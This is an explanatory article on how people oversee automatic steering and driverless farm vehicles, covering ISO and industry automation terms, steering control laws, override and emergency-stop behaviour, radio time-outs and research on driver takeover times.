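# Human oversight of semi-autonomous and manually driven farm vehicles

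## Manual, partly automated and driverless farm vehicles

A farm vehicle is a machine, such as a tractor, a combine harvester or a self-propelled sprayer, that works the land or the crop as it moves. A tractor works by pulling or carrying an implement, meaning a tool such as a plough, a seeder or a sprayer, and often powers it too. The operator has to control the vehicle's speed, its direction, and what the implement does to the soil or the crop. For most of the history of mechanised farming, one person in the cab controlled all three. Satellite guidance now handles the steering on many farms, and in the 2020s manufacturers began selling equipment that controls all three for part of the day with nobody aboard.

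The operator is the person responsible for the vehicle while it works. The operator may be in the cab, at the field edge with a tablet, or in an office several miles away (a remote supervisor). How much the operator has to do depends on the job as much as on the machine.

### One tractor through a working day

To sow a field, a driver takes a tractor and a folded seeder along a public road, turns in at the gate, unfolds the seeder and lines up along one side of the field. The driver then works in long parallel runs. Each run ends at the headland, the strip where tractors turn. There the driver slows down, lifts the seeder out of the ground, turns, finds the next run and lowers the seeder again. The seed runs out every so often. Eventually something jams the seeder, perhaps a stone or a wad of old straw, and the driver has to stop, shut off the drive to the seeder, climb down and clear it.

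| Step | Manual driving | Automatic steering | No driver aboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road to the field | Driver controls speed, steering and implement | Driver controls all three | A person drives and controls all three |
| Entering the field | Driver controls all three | Driver controls all three and sets the line to follow | A person drives in, records the boundary and starts the job |
| Working pass | Driver controls all three | System steers; driver controls speed and implement | System controls all three |
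| Turn at the headland | Driver controls all three | Driver controls all three, unless the tractor has turn automation | System controls all three |
| Refilling | Driver parks and refills | Driver parks and refills | System stops the machine; usually a person refills it |
| Clearing a blockage | Driver stops, gets down and clears it | Driver stops, gets down and clears it | System or supervisor stops the machine; a person travels out and clears it |

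Automatic steering changes little of this day. According to *Da assistência à autonomia*, a column in the Brazilian newspaper Estado de Minas, a satellite receiver with a correction signal keeps the tractor within centimetres of a planned line while the driver supervises and manages speed and turns. The column cites figures from Embrapa, Brazil's agricultural research corporation, and from industry bodies that show the same machine doing 10–15% more work and overlap between passes falling to 3–5%.

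Manufacturers then add functions one at a time. Section control switches off parts of a sprayer or seeder where they would cover the same ground twice. John Deere, the American tractor maker, sells turn automation in the same licence as its automatic steering. With all these functions on, a driver may complete a pass and a turn while barely touching the controls, but still sits in the cab and is responsible for what the machine does.

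PTx's *Autonomous Retrofit Kit*, from the precision-farming business of the tractor maker AGCO, describes a kit that makes existing tractors driverless. The operator first drives once round the field to record its boundary, and also drives round any fixed obstacles. The operator then checks the result on a screen and chooses a path plan, after which the system steers the tractor and raises and lowers the implement. On John Deere's system, the tractor starts, scans its surroundings and signals "all clear" before it moves off. Sixteen cameras cover all sides of the tractor, and software takes about a tenth of a second to classify the ground ahead as safe to drive over or not. The operator can watch live video and adjust the speed from an app, according to TechRadar's *The rise of the autonomous farm* (2026), which a John Deere manager wrote.

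*Meet the First U.S. Farmer to Plant His Entire Crop Autonomously* (Morgan, 2026) describes a day of planting by Quint Pottinger, a Kentucky farmer who fitted a retrofit kit to a fairly small tractor after three years of drought and used it to plant 2,000 acres in spring 2026. At about 5:30 in the morning, Pottinger sent a text message that woke the tractor's computer. By six he had checked the cameras and started the job, and the tractor planted until around midnight.

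A driverless tractor still needs a person when something goes wrong. In *Tira o operador da cabine e coloca no tablet* (2026), an interview in the Brazilian newspaper GZH, José Bueno, who runs PTx's sales in Latin America, describes what happens when a dog crosses in front of the tractor. The tractor stops, waits a few seconds and carries on if the dog has moved. If the dog is still there, the tractor stays stopped and sends a message and a stream of pictures from every side until somebody decides whether to let it continue or to go and look. If a tine breaks on a subsoiler (an implement that loosens deep soil), somebody has to drive out and repair it.

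Loading and unloading are similar. PTx also sells a driverless grain cart, a trailer that carries grain away from a combine. The cart can drive itself to the loading zone, but PTx's *OutRun Harvest with Autonomous Technology* (2025) specifies that an operator must still empty it into the truck. In the table above, driverless vehicles still involve a person at four of the six steps.

### What the ISO terms mean

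People in the trade use "autonomous" loosely, for anything from a tractor that steers itself to one that works alone all night. In July 2024, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) tried to make the usage more precise with ISO 18497-1, the first part of a safety standard that also sets design requirements. ISO's *Agricultural machinery and tractors* (2024) bases its vocabulary on two distinctions.

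One distinction concerns functions, the things a machine does, such as propelling itself, steering, braking or lifting an implement. A function is non-automated if the operator works it, and automated if it follows defined rules, which may include artificial intelligence. The other distinction concerns modes. In manual mode an operator controls the functions, while in autonomous mode the machine performs them without operator interaction. An automated function can also run in manual mode, as automatic steering does when a driver is in the seat.

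Four terms cover the combinations over an operating cycle, the complete set of tasks in a defined operation. ISO illustrates them all with the height of an implement above the ground:

- *Manual non-automated*: only non-automated functions, in manual mode for the whole cycle. The operator adjusts the height by hand.
- *Partially automated*: non-automated and automated functions together, still in manual mode for the whole cycle. The operator chooses a height and the machine holds it.
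- *Semi-autonomous*: automated functions run in autonomous mode for part of the cycle, and an operator completes other tasks in manual mode. The machine sets the height itself some of the time and holds the operator's chosen height the rest of the time.
- *Autonomous*: automated functions run in autonomous mode for the whole cycle. The machine sets the height throughout.

Under each definition, ISO repeats that the term is "not a level or a category of a machine". This has some odd results. ISO's other example of a semi-autonomous machine is one that cultivates a whole field with no operator interaction, but that an operator drives by hand for other jobs. A tractor that tills all night with an empty cab and pulls a trailer with a driver the next morning is therefore semi-autonomous, although most people who saw it tilling would call it autonomous.

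ISO also defines operator interaction broadly. The definition excludes programming and setting up the machine beforehand, but includes starting or stopping a function and giving the machine information to deal with an exception. Bueno's supervisor, who looks at the picture of the dog and tells the tractor to carry on, is interacting in this sense. Read strictly, the definition seems to make any machine that depends on such answers semi-autonomous, even if it has no seat, though ISO's drafters may not have intended to go that far.

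### Why ISO turned down the six driving levels

*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering standards body SAE International, sets out a different scheme, familiar from writing about self-driving cars. Its levels run from Level 0 (no driving automation) through driver assistance, partial, conditional and high automation to Level 5 (full driving automation). Each level describes how the driver and the system divide the task of driving on a road.

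ISO states that it "deliberately" did not choose these levels as a basis. It reasons that the risks of farm machines and their functions vary too much for anyone to write accurate safety requirements from the combination of functions and modes alone. A slow weeding robot and a heavy tractor with a disc harrow, for example, might share a combination but have little else in common. ISO wants separate standards for particular kinds of machine, all built on the same general principles. The two documents also barely overlap in scope, since SAE's levels apply to roads and ISO 18497-1 excludes work on public roads.

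A driving scale also fits tractors poorly because a tractor's movement serves its work, which dictates speed, path and timing, whereas a car's whole job is to drive. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (Felske, Redenius and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses two axes, one for automation of the driving and one for automation of the work process. The team, from the German manufacturer CLAAS and two universities, still borrows SAE's levels for the driving axis. On a chart with these axes, a combine that adjusts its own threshing while a person steers sits in the opposite corner from a tractor that steers itself while a person adjusts the seeder, a difference that a single number would hide.

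Levels of automation can suit some off-road machines. The vocabulary that BSI, the British standards body, publishes for earth-moving machinery defines them, and writers in the farm industry still use them. In May 2025 the Association of Equipment Manufacturers, a North American trade group, issued its own six-step scale in *Levels of Autonomy for Non-Road Equipment* (2025). One of those involved says in *Guidance Document Clears Up Ambiguity Around Non-Road Equipment Autonomy* (Wartgow, 2025) that the group started from SAE's version because people already knew it, but "did not copy" it.

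Section control on a sprayer is Level 1 on AEM's scale, and applying several products at varying rates is Level 2. At Level 3, the operator actively supervises, either aboard or remotely. The farm example is targeted spraying combined with automatic steering. At Level 4, the operator supervises passively, and the machine passes anything it cannot handle to the operator. Level 5 needs no supervision. The farm example is a sprayer that also refills itself, so much of the difference between Levels 4 and 5 is the refilling step in the table above.

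The same level number can mean different things on different scales. The Brazilian column puts automatic steering at Level 2, but on AEM's wording, automatic steering that works independently of everything else on the tractor looks more like Level 1. In ISO's terms it is partially automated either way, which slightly favours ISO's approach. The levels are still useful for telling a newcomer roughly how much a machine does.

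### Sharing a space, sharing a task and supervising

None of these terms describes how people and machines relate to each other in the field. Robotics has useful terms for this, and most of their definitions come from factories and warehouses.

*The path towards contact-based physical human-robot interaction* (2024) defines coexistence as people and robots operating in the same environment without interfering with each other. *A Collaborative Robot-Assisted Manufacturing Assembly Process* (2024) adds that, because nothing physically separates the two, the robot needs a safety system that stops it when someone enters its workspace. This requirement matters on farms, where a worker mending a fence may coexist with a driverless tractor cultivating the same field.

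Cooperation means sharing a task. For example, a combine driver cooperates with a driverless grain cart by calling it alongside and unloading grain into it while both are moving. Factory researchers would probably call this collaboration, a term they reserve for people and robots working on the same thing at the same time, but the looser sense of cooperation is enough for farm vehicles.

Supervision means watching the machine's work and stepping in when necessary. The person and the machine need not share a space or a task. *FORMIGA*, a paper on managing fleets of field robots, observes that farm and forestry robots often depend on supervision because their autonomy is incomplete. One person may have all three relations with a machine in an afternoon. The combine driver cooperates with the cart during unloading, supervises it on the tablet afterwards, and merely coexists with it when walking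 across the stubble.

Supervising an automated machine requires situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. Supervision can suffer from automation complacency, which means monitoring an automatic system less than its real failure rate warrants. Both matter at AEM's Level 2, where the machine manages most of the functions but the operator is solely responsible for situation awareness. For road vehicles, SAE International likewise holds that a driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the driver's role but is neglecting it.

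### What farmers can buy in late 2026

Automatic steering is now routine. Surveys by a University of São Paulo laboratory, which the Brazilian column cites, found that it was the most common precision farming technology among Brazilian growers who use any.

Driverless equipment is much rarer and comes in two main forms. One is the conventional tractor with added sensors and computers. PTx has sold its grain-cart kit since 2025 and now also offers driverless tillage, rolling and harrowing. Mark (2026) describes the result as a digital driver that can plan and carry out a simple field task with little human input (*Retrofit PTx OutRun system makes tillage tractors driverless*). John Deere builds the necessary components into some large tractors and tillage implements at the factory and has an upgrade for older ones, but orders for its driverless tillage system "will open up soon", according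 to its website. For orchards and vineyards, the software company Agtonomy supplies a system for tractors of 45 to 112 horsepower, according to Power Progress' *Agtonomy brings practical automation to agriculture*.

The other form is a purpose-built machine, often small and without a cab. Hill (2026), in *More driverless tech for Amos Power's 85hp electric tractor*, reports that an American firm hopes to emulate the Dutch company AgXeed, the usual reference point, with a driverless tractor on twin tracks. In Italy, ten driverless orchard vehicles from FieldRobotics, a company with roots in the University of Bologna, work in six regions. They mow, spray and turn at the end of a row without help, but current rules keep them under an operator's supervision, according to *Ne mazot ne de sürücü gerekiyor* in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü. California's rule about an operator at the controls is a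 similar constraint. CNH, the maker of New Holland tractors, has developed a cabless electric tractor for the same kind of crops as the Italian vehicles. Its director of powertrain innovation told a panel, as reported by iVT International, that removing the cab also removes the operator's exposure to chemicals.

Driverless farm vehicles mostly do repetitive jobs inside a known boundary. Harvesting is harder to automate, and Pottinger still put a driver in the combine after planting everything without one.

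Manufacturers mostly expect hybrid tractors over the next few years, according to an industry report by the technology firm Hexagon, summarised in FarmingUK's *Driverless tractors promise farm savings but hurdles remain, report finds*. A person drives a hybrid to the field, then switches it to autonomous operation for a job such as cultivation or drilling. Hybrids let farmers adopt automation gradually, and some can start with a tractor they already own, which helps because price is one of the main obstacles. Other obstacles are patchy mobile coverage and a shortage of people who can maintain the equipment. Hybrids also seem practical because somebody has to get the tractor down the road, and a tractor with a cab can do other work when it gets home.

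Hexagon supplies positioning equipment for AgXeed's machine, so it has a commercial interest in promoting full autonomy, which makes its caution about the near term more persuasive. Bernardo de Castro, its vice-president for agricultural strategy, expects predominantly autonomous machinery to begin reaching dealers in five to ten years. James Szabo, another contributor to the same report, thinks fully autonomous farms could be several decades away.

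## Engaging, overriding and stopping automatic control

A driver who uses automatic steering engages and overrides it many times a day. The driver can take back control in several ways, each of which stops some functions and leaves others running. A driver in a hurry needs to know which functions each method stops.

### How automatic steering follows a line

Automatic steering repeats four steps several times a second:

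1. A satellite receiver, usually on the cab roof, finds the tractor's position.
2. A computer works out how far the tractor is from the planned line and how far its heading differs from the line's direction.
3. A formula, the steering law, turns those two errors into an angle for the front wheels.
4. A valve or motor turns the wheels while a sensor measures their angle, until the measured angle matches the command.

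One older John Deere retrofit system stays disabled until the user calibrates it, according to *AutoTrac Controller—Raven*, ManualsOnline's copy of the maker's fault list.

A simple steering law is:

δ = −(k₁e + k₂θ)

Here *e* is the tractor's distance from the line in metres, positive to the right. The heading error *θ* is in degrees, positive when the tractor points to the right of the line's direction. The commanded angle of the front wheels, *δ*, is also positive to the right. The gains *k₁* and *k₂* set how strongly the system reacts to each error, and the minus sign makes the tractor steer back towards the line.

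Suppose *k₁* is 10° per metre and *k₂* is 1. A tractor 0.2 metres right of the line and pointing 1° to the right gets a command of −(10 × 0.2 + 1 × 1) = −3°, so its wheels turn 3° left. If its axles are 2.8 metres apart and it holds that wheel angle for one second at 7 km/h, it turns about 2° and then points 1.1° to the left. It is still about 0.2 metres from the line, but the new command is only −(2 − 1.1) = −0.9°, so the wheels start to straighten well before the tractor reaches the line. Without the heading term, the tractor would cross the line at an angle and weave from side to side.

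Commercial steering laws are more elaborate, but users can still adjust how strongly some of them react. John Deere's *Steering Response Rate* has the user drive parallel to the line and 1.2 metres off it, engage the steering, and watch whether the tractor returns to the line too slowly, because the response is too weak, or overshoots because it is too strong. The user then changes the setting in steps of 10, between 50 and 200.

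Torrance (2020), in *Development of Comparative Test Protocols for the Assessment of Autonomous Tractor Performance*, tested a John Deere 6120R for an engineering degree at the University of Southern Queensland. A spike on the tractor scratched its path into the soil. On straight runs in opposite directions, the scratches were 2 cm apart. The difference reached 13 cm on curves, and the error was 11 cm when the tractor crossed an irrigation bank at 60°. The figure for the bank came from the tractor's own screen, so it would not include any receiver error. John Deere had declined to help log the data directly, citing intellectual property.

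### From off to engaged

ISO 10975 is the safety standard for automatic guidance on tractors and self-propelled machines that need an operator aboard. ISO 18497 covers driverless machines. ISO published the second and current edition of ISO 10975 in September 2023. The proposal for the revision, BSI's *ISO/NP 10975 Tractors and machinery for agriculture*, noted that the old text did not address electric machines, or guidance that relies only on a camera or on feelers touching the crop. ISO lists three main changes: limits of operation, further conditions in the clause on changes of state, and installation instructions for retrofit kits.

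The first edition of ISO's *Tractors and machinery for agriculture* (2009) defines three states for a steering system. A disabled system is off or not prepared to steer, an enabled system is ready and waiting for a command, and an active system is steering. John Deere's display divides the same sequence into four stages and shows them as quarters of a circle. Neither scheme has a separate "paused" or "fault" state, though drivers will encounter both.

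| Condition | ISO 10975 (2009) | John Deere's display | What brings it about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Disabled | One or two quarters | Starting the engine, or switching steering off |
| Ready | Enabled | Three quarters | Operator switches steering on, with a line set, a satellite signal and no faults |
| Engaged | Active | Full circle | Operator presses the resume switch |
| Paused | Enabled or disabled | Usually three quarters | Operator turns the wheel |
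| Fault | Enabled or disabled | Less than a full circle, with a code for the reason | A part fails or the signal disappears |

The operator must always give a command before the system enters the active state, so a tractor that drives onto a line with its steering ready must not start steering by itself. ISO's 2009 edition also requires a sound whenever the system enters or leaves the active state, and prohibits the system from moving the steering while the machine is stationary.

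John Deere's resume switch works only if the operator is in the seat, the tractor points within 80° of the line's direction, and the tractor is no farther from the line than 40% of the spacing between lines. With lines 12 metres apart, the tractor can be up to 4.8 metres off. At that distance, the simple law above would command 48°, slightly more than the 45° that Torrance measured as the 6120R's limit, so a real controller has to cap its commands.

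Automatic steering also depends on speed. John Deere's *Minimum and Maximum Speeds* gives a range of 0.5 to 36 km/h for wheeled row-crop tractors with built-in automatic steering. The upper limit is 40 km/h for sprayers and 22 km/h for combines. Most machines that can steer automatically in reverse can do so at up to 10 km/h, many of them for only 45 seconds at a time. The automatic steering on Torrance's tractor also timed out after 45 seconds in reverse, and the driver had to pull forward before engaging it again.

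The condition on signal quality is less strict. Under ISO's 2009 edition, a system that relies on satellites alone must leave the active state when it can no longer fix its position accurately enough, but a system with several sources may continue until it has lost them all. For example, John Deere sells row sensors that feel the crop and work with satellite positioning, and the system can continue with either if the other is lost. According to an older John Deere manual on ManualsOnline, the steering also stays engaged for three minutes on a weaker correction signal before it disengages. This avoids needless interruptions, although the passes may be less accurate during that time.

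Faults can prevent automatic control from engaging. When Torrance unplugged the satellite receiver, the tractor displayed an error and would not engage automatic steering or turning, but the programmed implement sequences still worked if the driver pressed the buttons. Some faults clear on a second attempt. For one fault in a retrofit steering motor, Trimble's *EZ-Pilot Steering System* (2014) advises the dealer to turn the motor by hand and re-engage, and to replace the motor if the fault persists.

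### What each override stops

The table shows what an operator's action does to the John Deere 6120R and, in the last two rows, to a remote-controlled mower. The power take-off (PTO) is the rotating shaft that a tractor uses to drive an implement.

| Action | Steering | Travel | Power to the implement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning the steering wheel | Automatic steering stops | Continues | Continues |
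| Pressing the brake | Automatic steering stayed on in Torrance's test | Stops | Continues |
| Selecting neutral | Automatic steering stops | Stops | Continues |
| Switching steering off | Automatic steering stops | Continues | Continues |
| Leaving the seat | Automatic steering stops after 7 seconds | Depends on other interlocks | Depends on other interlocks |
| Switching the PTO off | Automatic steering stays on | Continues | Stops |
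| Mower: pressing emergency stop | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| Mower: losing the radio signal | Stops | Stops | Stops |

**Turning the wheel** is the quickest way to take over the steering. ISO's 2009 edition lets makers detect the turn by its speed, its distance, or the hydraulic pressure or flow. The automatic steering must disengage if the wheel turns at 50° per second or faster, or by 30° or more, depending on which the maker measures. The driver must never need more than 250 newtons of force, roughly what it takes to hold up 25 kg. Torrance found that even a slight turn was enough, and warned that a driver could knock the wheel and switch the automatic steering off by accident. Turning the wheel also cancels an automatic headland turn, but it does not slow the tractor, so a driver who swerves round a person still has to brake.

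**Braking.** On the 6120R, pressing the brake pedal disengages the clutch and stops the tractor. With a raised plough on the back, the tractor stopped from 12 km/h in less than a second. Automatic steering and turning stayed on, which Torrance considered useful for letting an animal pass. However, John Deere now lists slowing below 0.5 km/h among the things that disengage automatic steering, so a driver who has braked to a stop should check the display before setting off again.

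Pressing the steering button on the screen stops only the steering. How the driver switches the system off affects how quickly automatic steering can restart. On John Deere machines with a separate road switch, turning that switch off drops the display to one quarter and starts a 30-second timer. If the driver turns the switch back on within 30 seconds, one press of the resume switch restarts the steering. After that, the driver has to enable the system again first. John Deere tells drivers to switch the system off before they enter a road, and ISO's 2009 edition requires the operator's manual to include the same instruction.

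John Deere's automatic steering disengages when the operator has been out of the seat for more than seven seconds. At 7 km/h, the tractor covers about 14 metres in that time. Some machines without a working seat switch use an activity monitor instead, which disengages the steering after seven minutes if it detects no use of the controls. At that speed, the tractor could travel about 800 metres before the steering disengages. An older version, documented on ManualsOnline, displays a 15-second warning that the driver can cancel with a button.

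The 2009 edition of the ISO standard requires the guidance system to stop steering within ten seconds of an indication that the operator is absent or inactive. A monitor that takes minutes to detect absence or inactivity may therefore still comply. The standard covers only the guidance system, so it does not require the tractor to stop or the PTO to switch off when the seat is empty.

**Stopping the implement.** The 6120R's PTO has a yellow master switch. The driver has to push the switch down and forward together to start the PTO, but only has to tap it backwards to stop it. Moving the manual controls for the rear hitch, the PTO or the hydraulic valves also overrides the automatic sequence, though neither action affects the steering.

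**Emergency stop.** The 6120R has no dedicated emergency stop. Torrance treated neutral as the nearest substitute because it stops both travel and automatic steering, and did not test the ignition key for fear of damaging the tractor. Driverless machines need a more obvious stop. Kilter, which makes a field-spraying robot, puts a button at each end of the spray boom. Pressing either one stops both the spraying and the driving. To restart the robot, someone must reset the button by hand and then confirm in an app. AgXeed's *Deploying an AgBot into the field for the first* describes emergency buttons around the driverless tractor and on its remote control. The machine checks these buttons as it starts up.

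**Wireless stop.** McConnel's *Safety Devices & Emergency Stop*, from the manual for a remote-controlled mower, describes stop buttons on both the machine and the remote control. Within 0.2 seconds, either button switches off the engine, halts the mower and disables the entire electrical system. This is much more drastic than the controls in the first six rows of the table. Unlike a driver in a cab, who can choose what to stop, a person on a bank 50 metres away mainly needs everything to stop at once.

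### Switching or blending

All the steering overrides above are all-or-nothing. Either the system turns the wheels or the driver does. Engineers working on cars have studied an alternative, blended control, in which both act on the steering at the same time. Wang, Na and colleagues (2020), in *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control*, give the usual formula:

u = λu_h + (1 − λ)u_c

Here *u_h* is the driver's steering input, *u_c* is the computer's, and *u* is what reaches the vehicle. The weight *λ* runs from 0, when the computer has full control, to 1, when the driver does. Suppose a driver steers 10° left to miss a rock while the computer steers 2° right to hold its line. With *λ* at 0.5, the wheels turn 4° left, which may not be enough to miss the rock. Designers can avoid this by raising *λ* when the driver pushes harder, though blending then starts to resemble an ordinary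 override.

Haptic shared control also blends the driver's and computer's steering, but through touch. A motor applies force to the steering wheel the driver is holding, so the driver can feel the computer's steering input. Wang and colleagues cite experiments with road vehicles in which this continuous feedback worked better than switching between manual and supervised driving, and reduced distraction and workload. These findings may not apply to field work, where much of the appeal of automatic steering is that the driver can let go of the wheel and look back at the seeder.

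Farm products seem to use switching. John Deere's automatic steering disengages when the driver turns the wheel and stays off until the driver presses the resume switch. ISO's 2009 edition effectively requires this disengagement, since a system that kept steering after the driver had turned the wheel 30° would break the standard's rule on leaving the active state. CNH takes a similar approach to automatic headland turns. Jackson, the company's vice-president for user experience and design, explains that the system first monitors the operator making a turn and suggests improvements. It makes the turn hands-free only after the operator assigns it the task.

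Farm machines do share work with the driver in a looser sense, because the driver can manage the speed while the system steers. Wang and colleagues call this task-level sharing, giving the example of a car driver who steers while adaptive cruise control manages the speed.

Tractors have separate brakes for the left and right rear wheels, and pressing one pulls the tractor to that side. In one test, Torrance pressed one brake for 10 to 20 seconds with automatic steering on. The tractor first moved 6 cm off its line, then steered against the brake and cut the error to 2 cm. After the driver released the brake, the tractor swung as much as 9 cm off its line and took about five seconds to settle. The system corrected for the braking much as it would for a slope or a heavy load, so a driver cannot rely on one brake to guide the tractor away from an obstacle while automatic steering is on.

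### Losing track of the mode

A modern tractor can have several automatic functions running at once, and one action by the driver may cancel some of them but not others. This can lead to mode confusion, in which the driver believes the machine is in one mode when it is in another. The driver then expects it to do something it will not do, or is surprised by something it does.

According to John Deere's *Max In-Field Speed*, if the driver changes speed by hand during an automatic headland turn, the system stops applying its own speed limits for the turn and the field. It continues to steer the turn and to raise and lower the implement. A driver used to cancelling the turn with one movement of the steering wheel could reasonably expect a manual speed change to cancel it too.

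Some functions are also linked. According to John Deere, switching on automatic turning on one of its displays also switches on the implement sequences, and switching off the sequences disables automatic turning. A driver who only wants to stop the seeder from lifting by itself may therefore find that the tractor no longer turns automatically at the end of the field.

Alarms can mislead as well. Torrance narrowed the headland on the tractor's map from 16 metres to 10, so that an automatic turn would cross the field boundary. The display warned of a possible collision and two stages of alarm sounded, but the tractor kept turning and the driver had to take evasive action. A driver who assumed that the tractor would stop because it had detected the problem would have hit the fence. No alarm sounded when the driver steered the tractor through the field gate by hand with the automatic functions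 idling. These tests covered one tractor with 2020 software and did not measure how often drivers misunderstand its functions.

Better displays would help. ISO's 2009 edition requires a visual indicator of the current state, but if the display has several pages, the indicator has to appear on only one of them. A driver looking at the seed-rate page might have to rely on the sound alone. On an older John Deere display, the message explaining why the steering had disengaged disappeared after three seconds, according to a manual on ManualsOnline, so a driver looking back at the implement could easily miss it. For automatic turning, John Deere now has a separate status for a system that is working but needs the operator's attention. This is an improvement because "on" and "off" cannot describe a machine that is turning normally but is about to need help.

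### When the stop button depends on a radio

Unlike a brake pedal, a remote stop button that works by sending a "stop" message does nothing when the message cannot get through. Hills, trees, a flat battery or another transmitter could all cause this. Clearpath Robotics, which makes general-purpose outdoor robots, warns that its navigation software keeps a vehicle driving if the WiFi drops out, and that the web page that controls it may then be unable to send a stop command.

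Usually, the remote control sends a steady stream of short messages, often called a heartbeat, and the machine may move only while they keep arriving. The machine therefore stops if the operator presses the stop button, the remote goes out of range or its battery runs down. ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot for small vehicles, triggers a failsafe when the time since the last heartbeat exceeds a set limit. McConnel's mower performs a full emergency stop when it goes out of range, something blocks the signal, the radio fails or another machine nearby uses the same frequency.

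The messages need protection because a machine that accepted the wrong heartbeat would keep going. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2017), the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for wireless machine controls, defines an address code, which lets a machine identify the messages meant for it, and an error-detection code, which lets it detect damaged ones. It also defines a neutral frame, a message that keeps the link alive without starting any dangerous motion. Numbering the messages also lets the machine reject old ones that arrive late. A draft of the second edition, IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2025), adds levels of protection against jamming and against attackers who record and replay messages. National committees finished voting on the draft in February 2026, but the 2017 edition remains in force.

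Stopping on loss of signal has a price, because radio links often drop out for a moment when nobody is in danger. A designer has to choose a time-out, *T*, the longest silence that the machine will tolerate. A vehicle moving at speed *v* travels a distance *vT* before it even begins to stop, so a short time-out is safer for anyone in its path. But a short time-out also turns more harmless gaps into false stops. If a link has *n* gaps a day with an average length of *m* seconds, and their lengths follow an exponential distribution (many short gaps and a few long ones), the expected number of false stops a day is:

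N = n × e^(−T/m)

In this formula, *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.72. Take an invented link with 100 gaps a day that last one second on average, and a machine that moves at 12 km/h:

| Time-out | Distance before stopping begins | False stops a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds | 0.7 metres | 82 |
| 2 seconds | 6.7 metres | 14 |
| 5 seconds | 17 metres | Fewer than 1 |

Nobody would tolerate 82 stops a day, especially if someone had to walk over and restart the engine after each one. A better radio would reduce both the danger and the nuisance, whereas changing the time-out reduces one but increases the other. A short time-out suits a mower whose operator stands nearby with a strong signal, but not a tractor that works all night on a patchy mobile network.

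AgXeed's *In which conditions does the connection work well?* describes a driverless tractor that receives position corrections over the mobile network and can work for up to 20 minutes after losing the connection before it stops the task. At 7 km/h it could cover 2.3 km in that time. This allowance is reasonable for a data link that mostly keeps the tractor on its line, but far too long for an emergency stop. If a supervisor can reach the tractor only through the same network, people near it depend on its obstacle sensors and the buttons on its sides until the connection returns or the tractor stops.

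## Handing control back to a driver

Drivers override automatic control because they have noticed something. In a handover, the machine starts the process, often while the driver is looking at the seeder or reading a message. The driver then needs time to understand the situation, and the tractor keeps moving in the meantime unless it has stopped by itself.

### Six steps and a time budget

A handover to a driver in the cab has six steps:

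1. The machine detects that it is reaching a limit, such as the end of its planned line, a poor satellite signal or an object ahead.
2. It alerts the driver with a sound, a light or a message.
3. The driver looks up, or round.
4. The driver works out what is wrong.
5. The driver acts, usually by steering or braking.
6. The driver regains stable control, so that the tractor holds the speed and course the driver wants.

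Suppose a hazard is *d* metres away when the machine could first detect it, and the tractor moves at *v* metres per second. The handover works only if:

d ÷ v > t₁ + t₂ + t₃ + t₄ + t₅ + t₆

Each *t* is the time that one step takes. A tractor at 12 km/h covers 3.3 metres a second, so it reaches a concrete water trough 30 metres ahead in 9 seconds. If the machine takes 1 second to detect the trough and sound an alarm, and the driver takes 2 seconds to look up, 2 to understand, 1 to act and 2 to settle the tractor on a new course, the steps take 8 seconds in total, leaving 1 second, or 3.3 metres. A driver who was twisted round in the seat and needed 2 more seconds to look forward would run out of time. So would a driver at 24 km/h, who has only 4.5 seconds.

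The table shows how far a vehicle travels during responses of different lengths.

| Total response | Tractor at 12 km/h | Sprayer at 24 km/h | Truck at 90 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 6.7 metres | 13 metres | 50 metres |
| 5 seconds | 17 metres | 33 metres | 125 metres |
| 15 seconds | 50 metres | 100 metres | 375 metres |

Adding up the time for each step gives a cautious estimate of how long a driver needs to take over, because the steps can overlap. For example, a startled driver may grab the wheel before understanding why. But a driver who decides to brake also needs room to stop.

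Many farm handovers are predictable. If a tractor can steer itself along a line but cannot turn at the headland, its computer can calculate well in advance when the driver will need to take over. A warning 33 metres before the end of the line gives the driver 10 seconds at 12 km/h. The worst case is when the machine reaches a limit it fails to detect, because the driver then gets no alert. DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, studied takeovers from automated road driving with a meta-analysis and a simulator experiment. It found that side tasks made takeovers less safe, especially when drivers had to notice for themselves that they needed to take over. A driver is in the same position when a tractor drifts slowly off its line without an alarm.

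### How long drivers take

No published experiment appears to have timed drivers taking back control of an automated tractor, combine or sprayer. The closest farm research concerns combine cabs. For *Stress-adaptive user interface for the networked agriculture*, Metzger, Lehr and Geimer logged a combine's controls during five hours of ordinary work in north-east Germany. They found that the driver often went up to two minutes without touching the controls, and a few times went between 4 and 15 minutes. They warn that boredom makes errors more likely when a driver has to take over from highly automated operation, but did not test this.

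Metzger (2026), in *Development of an assistant system for regulating the mental strain state*, tested people in a full-size cab with a simulated combine. Some drives ran automatically, while others required manual steering. Metzger measured mental strain rather than how quickly or well people took control, though the cab would suit a takeover experiment. The available takeover times come from cars and trucks.

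Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, reviewed earlier experiments and found that most put drivers under time pressure. They then asked 26 drivers in a simulator to hand over and resume control when nothing was wrong. The drivers either monitored the automated car or read a newspaper. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control at a simulated 70 mph, according to a summary on EE World Online, and those with a newspaper were slower and varied more. A tractor at 12 km/h would travel between 6 and 86 metres in that time.

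The longest times partly reflect that drivers had no reason to hurry, so they do not show how long a driver would need in an emergency. The spread of times matters more, because a time budget set at the median is too short for half the drivers. Eriksson and Stanton criticise designers who work only from mean or median times.

**Professional drivers.** Lotz, Russwinkel and Wohlfarth (2020) measured much shorter times in *Take-over expectation and criticality in Level 3 automated driving*. They recruited 27 professional truck drivers to take an automated Mercedes-Benz truck round a German test track at 90 km/h, and analysed data from 20. On the straights, the system drove while the drivers could play a geography quiz on a tablet. Some takeovers came with a 10-second countdown before a bend and others with an immediate alarm. In the most urgent kind, the truck also swerved. The drivers put their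 hands on the wheel and made their first reaction in under 2.4 seconds, and the average first reaction to the swerve took 0.81 seconds.

However, a first reaction is far from stable control. Lotz and colleagues measured the time until the driver moved a pedal by more than 5% or applied more than 1 newton-metre to the steering wheel, which is only a light tug. They could not measure how well the drivers then held their course, because the prototype could not locate itself precisely enough. They present their times as what to expect under optimal conditions.

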